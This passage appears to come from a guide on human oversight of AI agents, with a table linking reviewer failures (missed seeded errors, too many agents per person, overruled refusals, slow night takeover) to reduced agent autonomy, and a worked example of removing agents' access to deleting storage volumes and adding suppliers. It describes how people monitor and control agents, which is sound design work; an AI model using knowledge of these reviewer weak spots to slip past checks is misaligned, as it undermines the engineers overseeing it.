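| Engineers miss errors even when fresh, but find them once they see the full records | Requests lack the necessary facts | Less autonomy for those actions until better requests pass a new test |
| Engineers miss errors even with the full records | Too little skill | Less autonomy while they train |
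| Engineers cannot tell what the agents are doing, although the screen shows it | Too many agents for each person | Fewer agents |
| A manager overrules the trial refusal without a written reason | Authority exists only on paper | Less autonomy until a refusal holds |
| A night drill takes longer than the shop can afford to be down | Nobody can take over in time | More staff at night, or no risky actions by agents then |

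Reducing an agent's autonomy has to mean removing its access to an action, so that a person does the work or a fixed rule blocks it. Sending more approval prompts to engineers who already miss dangerous ones would make the problem worse. If the team catches 40 of the first 60 seeded errors, for example, the shop could have engineers delete storage volumes and add new suppliers by hand for the next six weeks, then see how many of the next 60 the team catches.
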